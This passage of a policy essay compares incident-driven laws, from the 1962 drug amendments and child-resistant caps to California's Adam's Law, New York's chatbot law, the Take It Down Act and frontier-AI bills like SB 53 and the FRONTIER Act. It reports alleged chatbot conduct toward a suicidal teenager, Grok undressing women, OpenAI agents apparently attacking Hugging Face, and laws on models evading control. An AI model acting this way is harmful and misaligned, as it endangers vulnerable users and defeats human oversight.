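Peltzman's test relied on doctors noticing when a drug did not work. Seidman points out that a doctor without large controlled experiments learns little from experience, so steady sales may only show that doctors kept believing in a drug, as Banbar's customers had. Peltzman also used expert ratings, which suggested that fewer than one in ten new chemical entities were ineffective, both before and after 1962.

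The FDA's review of the drugs it had approved before 1962 gave a much higher figure. According to a reply to Congress reproduced in Karst (2016), *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, the review found about 2,225 of roughly 3,400 drugs effective for at least one use, so about a third failed. The two figures measure different things, because the FDA counted every approved product, including combinations of old ingredients, while Peltzman's experts rated new ingredients. The FDA's figure is still strong evidence that the pre-1962 market contained many useless products. The review has been so slow that the FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on some combination hormone tablets from May 2026.

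*The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a 2016 reply to Peltzman, objects more generally that without a regulator to judge trials, companies that run cheap, poor trials drive out those that run good ones, so nobody learns which drugs work. Peltzman's calculation, however, compares regulation with a market in which doctors eventually learn which drugs work.

At a 1973 subcommittee hearing, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one valuable drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman said he was not a pharmacologist and that his case also rested on drugs nobody had developed, but he mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol. Practolol turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

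Nelson's demand was still an unfair test. Patients injured by an approved drug can testify, but those who die because nobody developed a drug do not know that one could have saved them. The FDA's commissioner said in 1974 that his agency could not find a single congressional hearing into its failure to approve a drug.

William Wardell, a pharmacologist, made the drug-by-drug comparison of British and American medicines that Nelson had asked for. He found that Britain had gained more from earlier access than it had lost through side effects. The FDA's director of drugs conceded in 1974 that some of the medicines unavailable in the United States offered real gains. Part of the delay, though, came from how the FDA applied the law. The agency approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block them.

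Later research has made the total harder to calculate. Mulligan cites work showing that reforms in 1992 benefited patients and drug developers with little loss of safety, which suggests that Congress could reduce the delays while keeping the effectiveness rule. On the benefit side, Hemphill and Sampat (2025), in *Patents, Innovation, and Competition in Pharmaceuticals*, trace the American generic drug industry to the FDA's review of old drugs. Once the agency had judged an old drug effective, it let other firms sell copies without repeating the trials. Generics saved American buyers $445 billion in 2023. An estimate made in 1973 could not have included that benefit, though the country might well have developed a generic industry some other way.

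### Breach notices and identity theft

States adopted breach-notification laws at different times between 2003 and 2018, so researchers could compare states with a law to states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1 percent on average.

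Breaches caused at most 35 percent of the identity thefts whose cause was known, so the laws probably reduced all identity theft by about 2 percent. Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reported the same 2 percent from the team's 2008 draft, which had data only to 2007. *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?*, from iTnews, quotes that draft as finding no statistically significant effect. The small benefit in the published version therefore depends on the years it covers.

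The laws can reduce harm by prompting people who receive breach letters to protect their accounts, or by prompting companies to improve their security. Neither effect is likely to be large if people throw the letters away or if few stolen records lead to fraud. iTnews put the chance of becoming a victim because of a breach at around 2 percent.

Comparing states with and without a law may understate what the laws did, because a company that encrypts its records in response to California's law also protects its customers in Ohio. Notices may also make people more likely to spot and report identity theft, which would raise the number of reports even if the crime became rarer.

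*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether data breach notification laws work "far from settled". One difficulty is that the laws differ in when a company must give notice, whether it must also tell a regulator, and whether customers can sue. A single average for all the laws, like the 6.1 percent, could combine some that work with others that do nothing. In an article described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, the legal scholar Aniket Kesari sorts the laws by such provisions. He compares each state with a "synthetic control", a weighted mixture of other states that closely matched the state's identity theft rate before its law.

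### Pilot hours and training records

Airline crashes are too rare for death counts alone to show which safety rule worked. In *How the 1500 Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (2026), the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, argues that the 1,500-hour requirement made flying safer. Its president, Jason Ambrosi, says passengers do not deserve "on-the-job training in an airliner".

For almost sixteen years after the Colgan crash, until the Washington collision in January 2025, no accident on a passenger flight by a major American airline or its regional partners killed more than one person. Regional airlines had several deadly crashes in the decade before Colgan, so the improvement was probably not luck. But the hours rule took effect only in August 2013, and the four and a half years between the crash and the rule were just as safe.

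Other changes overlapped with it. The 2010 Act also required training in stalls, and The Air Current traces most of the Act's mandates directly to existing recommendations. A witness told the Senate Commerce Committee that separate safety programmes were "the fundamental reason" for the country's safety record and that the rules that followed the Act were an additional improvement.

Researchers have therefore looked at how new pilots perform in airline training, using records of who finished the course and who needed extra sessions. *Analysis of Pilot Backgrounds and Subsequent Success in US Regional Airline Training*, the first of the Pilot Source Studies, covered pilots hired before the rule. Those who did best had 500 to 1,000 flight hours, advanced flight training at college and a degree in aviation. Earlier work as a corporate or airline pilot made no significant difference.

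The pattern held after the rule took effect. *Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) found that pilots with fewer total hours did better in training, as did younger pilots, former flight instructors, military pilots and those with fewer failed FAA tests. The Regional Airline Association's *Mind the Gap* adds that pilots hired within five years of graduating did better than those hired later. According to one regional airline's records, the 184 pilots it hired in the fifteen months after the rule took effect had far more hours than the 232 it hired between 2005 and 2008, but they needed more extra training and were less likely to finish.

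These studies do not show that flying more makes someone a worse pilot. An applicant with 4,000 hours may have been rejected by other airlines or may not have studied for years. Airlines were also hiring from a different pool after 2013, partly because of the rule. Training results are only a proxy for safety, and none of these studies connects them to accidents. Most of the organisations involved also have an interest in the answer. Regional airlines want more applicants, the Pilot Source Studies came from a body that accredits college aviation courses, and a shortage of pilots helps ALPA's members negotiate higher pay.

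Still, if 1,500 hours of flying prepared pilots much better than 500 or 1,000, their training results should have shown some sign of it, and the studies consistently suggest otherwise. They support the FAA's credit for degrees and military service better than they support the 1,500-hour requirement.

A cargo crash suggests that another of the Act's provisions, the pilot records database that Congress ordered in 2010, mattered more. In February 2019 an Atlas Air flight crashed near Houston, killing all three people aboard. The first officer had about 5,000 flight hours, but he had hidden some of his training failures at earlier airlines. He became disoriented after someone in the cockpit accidentally switched on the plane's go-around mode, and he pushed the nose down. The NTSB listed the FAA's delay in creating the database as a contributing factor.

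### Child-resistant caps, a law without an incident

Child-resistant packaging is a useful comparison because no single disaster prompted it. After American paediatricians reported that half of children's accidents involved poison, doctors, nurses and health officials began recording accidental swallowings, and aspirin was usually the most common, according to a book excerpt on Bunk. A public education campaign began in 1961, but hundreds of children still died of poisoning each year, according to the Maryland Poison Center's *Child-Resistant Packaging*. Congress passed the Poison Prevention Packaging Act in 1970, and its rules covered aspirin from 1972 and most oral prescription medicines from 1974.

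Gregory Rodgers, an economist at the CPSC, published the main estimate for prescription medicines in 1996. He compared child deaths through 1992 with the number expected without the caps, adjusting for medicine use and the general decline in fatal childhood accidents. He estimated that the caps had cut the death rate by up to 45 percent and prevented about 460 deaths. The CPSC's *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, which includes aspirin and makes similar adjustments, puts the number of deaths prevented at about 700.

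In the 1980s, the economist W. Kip Viscusi had reached a much less favourable conclusion, finding that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisoning rates and that poisonings from painkillers as a whole had risen sharply since 1972. He attributed this to a "lulling effect", in which parents left the awkward caps off or trusted "childproof" bottles so much that they stopped putting them out of reach.

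More recent evidence supports part of his explanation. CNN (2020) reports a study of 4,496 calls to five American poison centres in 2017, which found that more than half of the children under five who had swallowed prescription pills got them after an adult had taken them out of the child-resistant packaging. But the calls don't include children whom the caps stopped, so the study cannot show how many poisonings the caps prevented.

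Rodgers and Viscusi also measured different outcomes. Rodgers counted deaths, while Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which children survive. A cap that slows a child down may give an adult time to step in before the dose is fatal. Many families also switched from aspirin to other painkillers in the 1970s, which would have increased poisonings from those products even if parents were just as careful as before. Rodgers's estimate has the firmer basis because it covers a longer period and the outcome that matters most. Viscusi was probably right that some parents became less careful, but the caps seem to have saved many more children than that carelessness harmed.

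### How few laws anyone has evaluated

Twelve American laws followed the incidents described so far, from the Seamen's Act of 1915 to the aircraft certification act of 2020. Researchers appear to have used a comparison group to study the effects of only two, the 1962 drug amendments and the breach-notification laws. For the drug amendments, they used a comparison with Britain to measure lost innovation, but nobody has measured the harm prevented nearly as well. The breach-notification laws therefore appear to be the only ones of the twelve with a controlled estimate of their effect on the harm they were meant to reduce.

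The evidence on the other laws is much thinner and consists mostly of government counts, surveys, audits and forecasts. There seem to be no studies of whether disclosures became rarer under the video and driver privacy laws.

We therefore don't know whether incident-driven laws do worse than others. Finding out would require representative samples of both kinds of law and a common measure of their results. The packaging law did better than the 1962 amendments on the available estimates, but one pair of laws can't settle the question. Most of the cost Peltzman measured also came from a rule that Kefauver had proposed before the public heard of thalidomide, so that cost is weak evidence against laws drafted in response to incidents.

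Incident-driven laws seem harder to evaluate, because a single event can persuade legislators to act before anyone has counted the harm. Doctors had recorded poisonings for years before 1970, so Rodgers had a baseline. NHTSA's routine statistics covered crashes on public roads, which left out most driveway deaths like Cameron Gulbransen's. The Act named after him required the agency to start a database of such deaths.

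## AI laws that followed harm to identified people

Several recent American AI laws followed harm to people whose names legislators knew. California's Adam's Law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025, which covers fake and stolen intimate images, followed a campaign by teenage girls whose classmates had made such images of them.

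### Two deaths and three bills

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become attached to a character on Character.AI, a service where users talk with invented personalities, and treated it as a romantic partner. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. The judge rejected the company's free-speech defence and let the case proceed as a product liability claim, and the case later settled, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

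In early 2025, California legislators introduced two bills on "companion chatbots". Senator Steve Padilla's SB 243 required companies to have a protocol for users who mention suicide. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1064 was much stricter. It would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of having sexual conversations with them.

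Both bills were pending when Adam died. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A letter from Steve Padilla's office (2025), dated the next day, described Adam's case to fellow legislators. On 13 October Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) and vetoed AB 1064, saying it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of the products. He promised to work on another bill the following year.

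In her office's *Governor Newsom Signs Social Media Warning Label and Nudification Legislation*, Bauer-Kahan spoke of more than 150 families who had lost a child "encouraged by companion AI". Two days later, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025) described the 150 as children who had died from "social media and AI harms", a much broader group. In its July 2026 analysis, the committee she chairs described the deaths of four minors after they used chatbots. Four deaths are reason enough to act, but they give little basis for estimating how common the harm is.

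The next bill came partly from the industry. OpenAI and Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, had been preparing rival ballot measures and merged them in January 2026, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reports. The joint measure covered age checks, emotional dependency, parental controls and advertising to children (Common Sense Media, 2026). Other child-safety groups objected to a company helping to write its own rules, and the sponsors dropped the measure. Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks then built SB 1119 on its framework. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, published by Padilla's office.

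Adam's Law was signed 17 months after the death it commemorates, which is quick for a named law. Its list of forbidden chatbot behaviour builds on AB 1064, a bill introduced before that death.

### What would have helped Adam

The Raines' complaint alleges that over several months ChatGPT validated Adam's suicidal thoughts, helped him plan his death, encouraged him to drink and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, and said in its reply to the court that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. The allegations have not been proved, and the counterfactual test below covers what the law would have done if they are true.

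In August 2025, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might refer someone to a helpline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

SB 243 would have done little for Adam. It mainly requires chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, and both sides agree that ChatGPT referred him to one. For users known to be minors, the law also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break.

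Adam's Law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), starts by requiring a company to determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. From 2027, phones and computers will pass apps an age bracket that a parent can set. Knowing Adam's age would have mattered only if OpenAI had treated 16-year-olds differently, and in April 2025 it had no separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

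The law limits a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. This would have cut Adam's use sharply, since the complaint says he spent several hours a day on ChatGPT. The limits address the weakness OpenAI described less precisely, because that weakness depends on the length of the conversation, not the time spent in one sitting. A user of 16 or 17 may reopen a stored conversation the next day, so it can keep growing one hour at a time. The statute mentions the danger that safety measures degrade and suggests limits on long conversations, but only as a condition for giving older teenagers a chatbot that remembers past conversations.

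California's statute requires a company that finds a "credible and imminent threat" of self-harm either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. This is weaker than the requirement Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, which reports that companies must alert parents.

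A less noticed section, which fits the allegations better, requires a company to notify a parent, if practicable, when it knows from a child's conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed. This duty has no helpline alternative. According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT about earlier attempts in the weeks before he died. Courts will have to decide whether an automated flag counts as knowing. If it does, this section would have required OpenAI to try to reach his parents while he was alive.

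The rules on chatbot behaviour closely match the allegations in the complaint. Companies must take "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or drinking, discouraging a child from confiding in an appropriate adult, claiming a special understanding of the child, or helping the child hide their chatbot use. A child who is harmed, or a parent acting for the child, can sue for breach of these rules but must prove that the breach caused the harm. OpenAI already had measures of this kind, so a case like Adam's would depend on whether it was reasonable to rely on them in long conversations. Wrongful-death suits like the Raines' continue under older law, which the statute leaves intact.

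The remaining provisions are less closely related to what happened. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess and reduce the risks to children, but the law does not require it to test long conversations. By January 2029, independent auditors will start checking whether companies follow the law. "Incident reporting" means the public can complain to the company or the Attorney General. No provision requires a company to report a death it learns of, although after the Firestone recall Congress required car makers to report deaths.

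### Whom Adam's Law leaves out

The new law does almost nothing for adults, although SB 243's suicide protocol still covers them. The committee's analysis lists eight cases in which people allege that a chatbot contributed to violence or self-harm, and three involved adults. One was a 23-year-old in Texas who died by suicide after a four-hour conversation with ChatGPT. The privacy group Oakland Privacy unsuccessfully asked for the bill to cover all users.

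Adam's Law covers general assistants. A definition limited to services like Character.AI would have missed the case that gave the law its name, because Adam first used ChatGPT for schoolwork. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which covers systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship. Eichen and Leong (2026), in a law firm analysis titled *Adam's Law*, expect it to reach some general-purpose chatbots even if their makers do not sell them as companions. The boundary is somewhat unclear, since almost any fluent chatbot can meet a social need if a lonely person uses it that way.

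Companies that bar minors are exempt from most of the law's duties. They must still check users' ages and publish their method, and public prosecutors can sue them if they don't. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that Anthropic, which does not allow users under 18, negotiated an exemption from the bill on this ground. Character.AI, the company in Setzer's case, also announced a ban on minors after the lawsuits, so it could now be exempt from most of the law too.

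The exemption makes sense if the age checks work. If a 15-year-old passes as an adult on such a service, the company does not seem to be bound by the rules on chatbot behaviour, and the family does not seem to have a right to sue under this statute. Barring children is cheaper than making a product safe for them, so the law gives companies a reason to exclude them, which is close to the outcome Newsom cited when he vetoed AB 1064.

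### What the companies won

OpenAI opposed state AI laws in 2025, and Forlini describes its work on SB 1119 as a reversal. OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary negotiated with the bill's authors, and a company spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". The table compares the June 2026 draft, as the committee summarised it, with the signed law.

| Subject | June 2026 draft | Signed law |
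|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Every year | Before a new or substantially changed chatbot |
| Audits | Every year, with reports to the Attorney General | Every two years, first by 2029; full report only on request "for cause"; smaller companies exempt until 2032 |
| Parental notice | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of any covered harm | For an imminent threat of self-harm, with the crisis line as an alternative |
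| Memory of past chats | Off, with chats deleted within 48 hours | Off, with exceptions for ages 16 and 17 |
| Family lawsuits | Actual and punitive damages | Actual damages; emotional harm must be serious |
| Notifications | Off at certain hours | Off unless a parent allows them |

"Smaller" here means revenue under $500 million a year. According to the bill digests on CalMatters (2026), one round of amendments added a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, and the next removed it. That duty would have been the most durable part of the law because it did not depend on a list of known harms.

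It is hard to tell which changes the companies caused. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* cites a Politico report that OpenAI's chief executive tried to reach the governor in the bill's last week, and that an amendment on Friday, 28 August, narrowed when families could sue. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke that week. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in support of the bill the same day.

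Several changes do match objections on record. The California Chamber of Commerce had called yearly assessments too prescriptive, punitive damages excessive and a ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies too subjective. The final text drops the first two and replaces the third with a ban on "excessive praise or flattery". OpenAI wanted to keep memory for teenagers. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory helps ChatGPT notice worrying patterns over time. That is a serious argument, and the exception for older teenagers applies only with safeguards.

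The industry also lost some points. The law still requires audits, sets time limits, allows private lawsuits and covers general assistants, all of which the trade group TechNet had opposed. Legislators had dropped an audit requirement from SB 243 a year earlier after similar objections. Over the summer, legislators also tightened parts of the new law, for example by adding a ban on simulating romantic interest in a child.

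TechNet complained that the bill duplicated SB 243, so the final text deletes SB 243's special protections for minors. The deletion takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacements start on 1 July. Unless legislators fix this possibly unintended gap, California will apparently have no statutory rule for those six months on break reminders for minors or on sexually explicit chatbot content for them. SB 243 also let an injured person claim at least $1,000 per violation, a fixed sum like the one that keeps the video privacy law in use, whereas Adam's Law requires a family to prove actual damages.

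### New York's list of banned features

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a chatbot law on 28 October 2026, citing "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, 2026, *As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action*). At the signing, she shared a letter from a California mother whose 16-year-old son had died by suicide after talking to a chatbot (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state's attorney general and Common Sense Media had helped develop the bill (*State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*).

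California regulates how companies manage risk, while New York bans twelve chatbot features. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), a chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal relationship, offer personal opinions, flatter, encourage secrecy, or facilitate self-harm. The ban protects every user unless the company has established, by means other than the user's own word, that the user is an adult. It applies to nearly any chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive replies, whether or not it can act as a companion. New York does not require time limits, audits or parental notices.

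These rules pass the counterfactual test more clearly than California's, because a ban on facilitating self-harm applies even if the company took reasonable precautions. They are also vaguer. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, says it is unclear where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The Business Council argues in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would in effect have banned minors from useful tools.

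The clause on memory could work against the law's purpose. It bars a chatbot from using what a minor said about their mental health more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. The legislators wanted to stop chatbots from exploiting these disclosures, but the clause has no safety exception, so a chatbot that learned on Monday that a child was suicidal could apparently not take that into account on Tuesday. California's definition of memory, by contrast, exempts information needed to keep the child safe.

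New York's bill also lost its strongest remedy. As introduced, *S. 9051* (2026) let injured users sue and presumed that a chatbot had contributed to self-harm it had encouraged, unless the company showed otherwise. That would have made causation much easier to establish. Only the attorney general can enforce the final law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The final text also omits an early draft's ban on chatbots calling themselves "I".

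McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are also trying to get states to write safety rules that exempt some of their key products.

### The Take It Down Act

In October 2023 a male high school student in Aledo, Texas, used an AI app to turn ordinary photographs of Elliston Berry, then 14, and several of her friends into fake nudes, which he spread on Snapchat. Berry's mother said it took almost nine months, and a call from Senator Ted Cruz's office, to get Snapchat to remove the pictures. Also in October 2023, Francesca Mani, 14, learned that boys at her school in Westfield, New Jersey, had done the same to her and other girls. Both Berry and Mani campaigned for a federal law.

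Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The victims were alive and spoke for themselves, and the law's title is an acronym rather than a victim's name. Unlike the chatbot laws, it targets other users and the platforms that kept the images online.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without consent, or to threaten to, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms that host users' content to remove such an image, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement. Victims have no right to sue under the Act.

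The removal duty passes the counterfactual test for Berry's nine months of waiting, but it would have done less on the first day, when her classmates were already sharing the pictures. The Act also does not regulate the app that made them. The weakness of that choice became obvious around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X had its built-in chatbot, Grok, edit photographs to undress large numbers of women and some children. Removal on request is slow because victims must first find the images, and a tool like Grok can produce them faster than victims can find them.

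Free-speech groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, objected mainly to the removal duty. A platform can be penalised for leaving an unlawful image up but not for taking down a lawful one in good faith, so its safest course is to remove whatever anyone complains about. American copyright law has a similar procedure, but unlike the Take It Down Act, it lets the poster contest the removal and penalises knowingly false claims. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a victims' group that had long wanted publishing such images to be a crime, also warned that people would misuse the removal section.

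The Act's criminal provisions took effect immediately. In April 2026 an Ohio man who had made sexual AI images of people he knew pleaded guilty, in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act. Platforms' duty to remove images began only on 19 May 2026. The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse, so outsiders will find it hard to count the victims it helps or the lawful posts taken down because of it.

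### Effects so far

The clearest effects of the chatbot deaths came before any of the new duties. OpenAI announced parental controls, with alerts when a teenager seems to be in acute distress, a week after the Raines sued. Character.AI announced its ban on minors that October. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026, less than two weeks before the Legislature passed Adam's Law. Lawsuits, publicity and the expected law all encouraged these changes, and nobody can now separate their effects. States are also still using older laws, and eight sued OpenAI under their consumer protection statutes in October 2026.

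A comparison of deaths before and after 2027 would probably detect no effect. More than 2,000 Americans aged 10 to 19 die by suicide each year, from many causes, and no agency records how many had confided in a chatbot. Companies' first yearly reports under SB 243 are not due until July 2027.

By LaCasse's count, twelve states had passed some form of chatbot safety law by July 2026, so researchers could in principle measure the laws' effects by comparing states, as they did for breach notice laws. But companies often offer the same product nationwide, which would hide the effect of any one state's law.

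Chatbot behaviour is easier to measure than deaths. Researchers can open accounts as 15-year-olds, hold conversations of several hundred messages, and record how often a chatbot encourages secrecy or fails to respond to signs of crisis. To have a baseline, they would have to start before 1 July 2027 for California's main duties and before 1 January for New York's.

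## Catastrophic AI risk: laws and bills before a catastrophe

California and New York have also passed laws about much larger harms from AI, before any such harm had happened. These laws cover frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Without an accident to examine, the drafters had to guess how an AI catastrophe would happen and how large it would be.

### From SB 1047 to the RAISE Act

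Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which the California Legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill required developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; or other harms of comparable severity.

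Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would punish developers for what other people did with their models and discourage them from releasing models openly. In a letter quoted in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic at first favoured deterrence over "pre-harm enforcement". It wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes, and not to prescribe precautions while best practice was still unsettled. After amendments, Anthropic decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

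Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he asked a group of academics for advice. Their report recommended transparency, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed that recommendation. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

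SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and follow it. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, defines that as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

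- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, but it gives no official the power to block a model and doesn't require reports of most near misses. In the version Newsom signed, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it injures or kills someone.

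New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with wording close to California's. They dropped the ban on release and cut the top fine to $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. The law takes effect at the start of 2027.

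*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because it would formalise practices that it and other leading companies already followed. Legislators can evidently regulate a technology before it causes a disaster, but so far they have done it by making existing voluntary commitments binding.

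### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill began as a discussion draft in June 2026, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such a clause. According to the legal research group LawAI, Trahan wrote that she was moved to support the bill by the announcement of how capable Anthropic's Mythos model was at cyberattacks. In AI debate, people call an event like this a warning shot, which makes a larger future danger believable without itself being a global catastrophe.

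Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). Congress had not passed it by early December.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company's duties grow with its size. Every developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases one, and must tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think that one occurred. Companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years must also publish a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit and report on the risks from models they use internally. Those that have spent $10 billion must also hire a government-licensed evaluator, who reports at least every six months. (Both tiers have revenue thresholds too.)

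The evaluator has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The evaluator would have no past deaths to count, unlike the regulators who considered rear-view cameras.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for 45 days after a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would bring fines of up to $10 million a day. In exchange, states could no longer impose their own rules on disclosure, audits or incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. They could still protect minors, so chatbot laws such as Adam's Law would survive.

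The news in July that OpenAI's AI agents had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, added to the pressure. On the day that Obernolte and Trahan introduced their bill, other House members responded to the attack by unveiling one that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). A month later Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had cosponsored FRONTIER, said he wanted to add rules on containing models to it and hold a committee vote in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 developed in a similar way, from pending bills that Congress strengthened after a disaster.

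### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The company said the bill put into legal form a framework it had advocated since June, which The Next Web had covered in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

The draft keeps SB 53's thresholds for damage and casualties. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

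Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check companies' models and practices. The companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to tell Commerce. Commerce would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend one (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026)). The model would stay available until the judge ruled, whereas FRONTIER would keep it off the market while the company contested the order.

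| Measure | Harm threshold | Time to report | Who can stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Mass casualties or $500 million | 72 hours | The developer had to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable |
| SB 53 | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | 15 days | No official |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As SB 53 | 72 hours | No official |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | As SB 53 | 72 hours | The Commerce Secretary |
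| Anthropic's draft | As SB 53 | 72 hours for an evaluator's warning | A federal judge |

### What the critics object to

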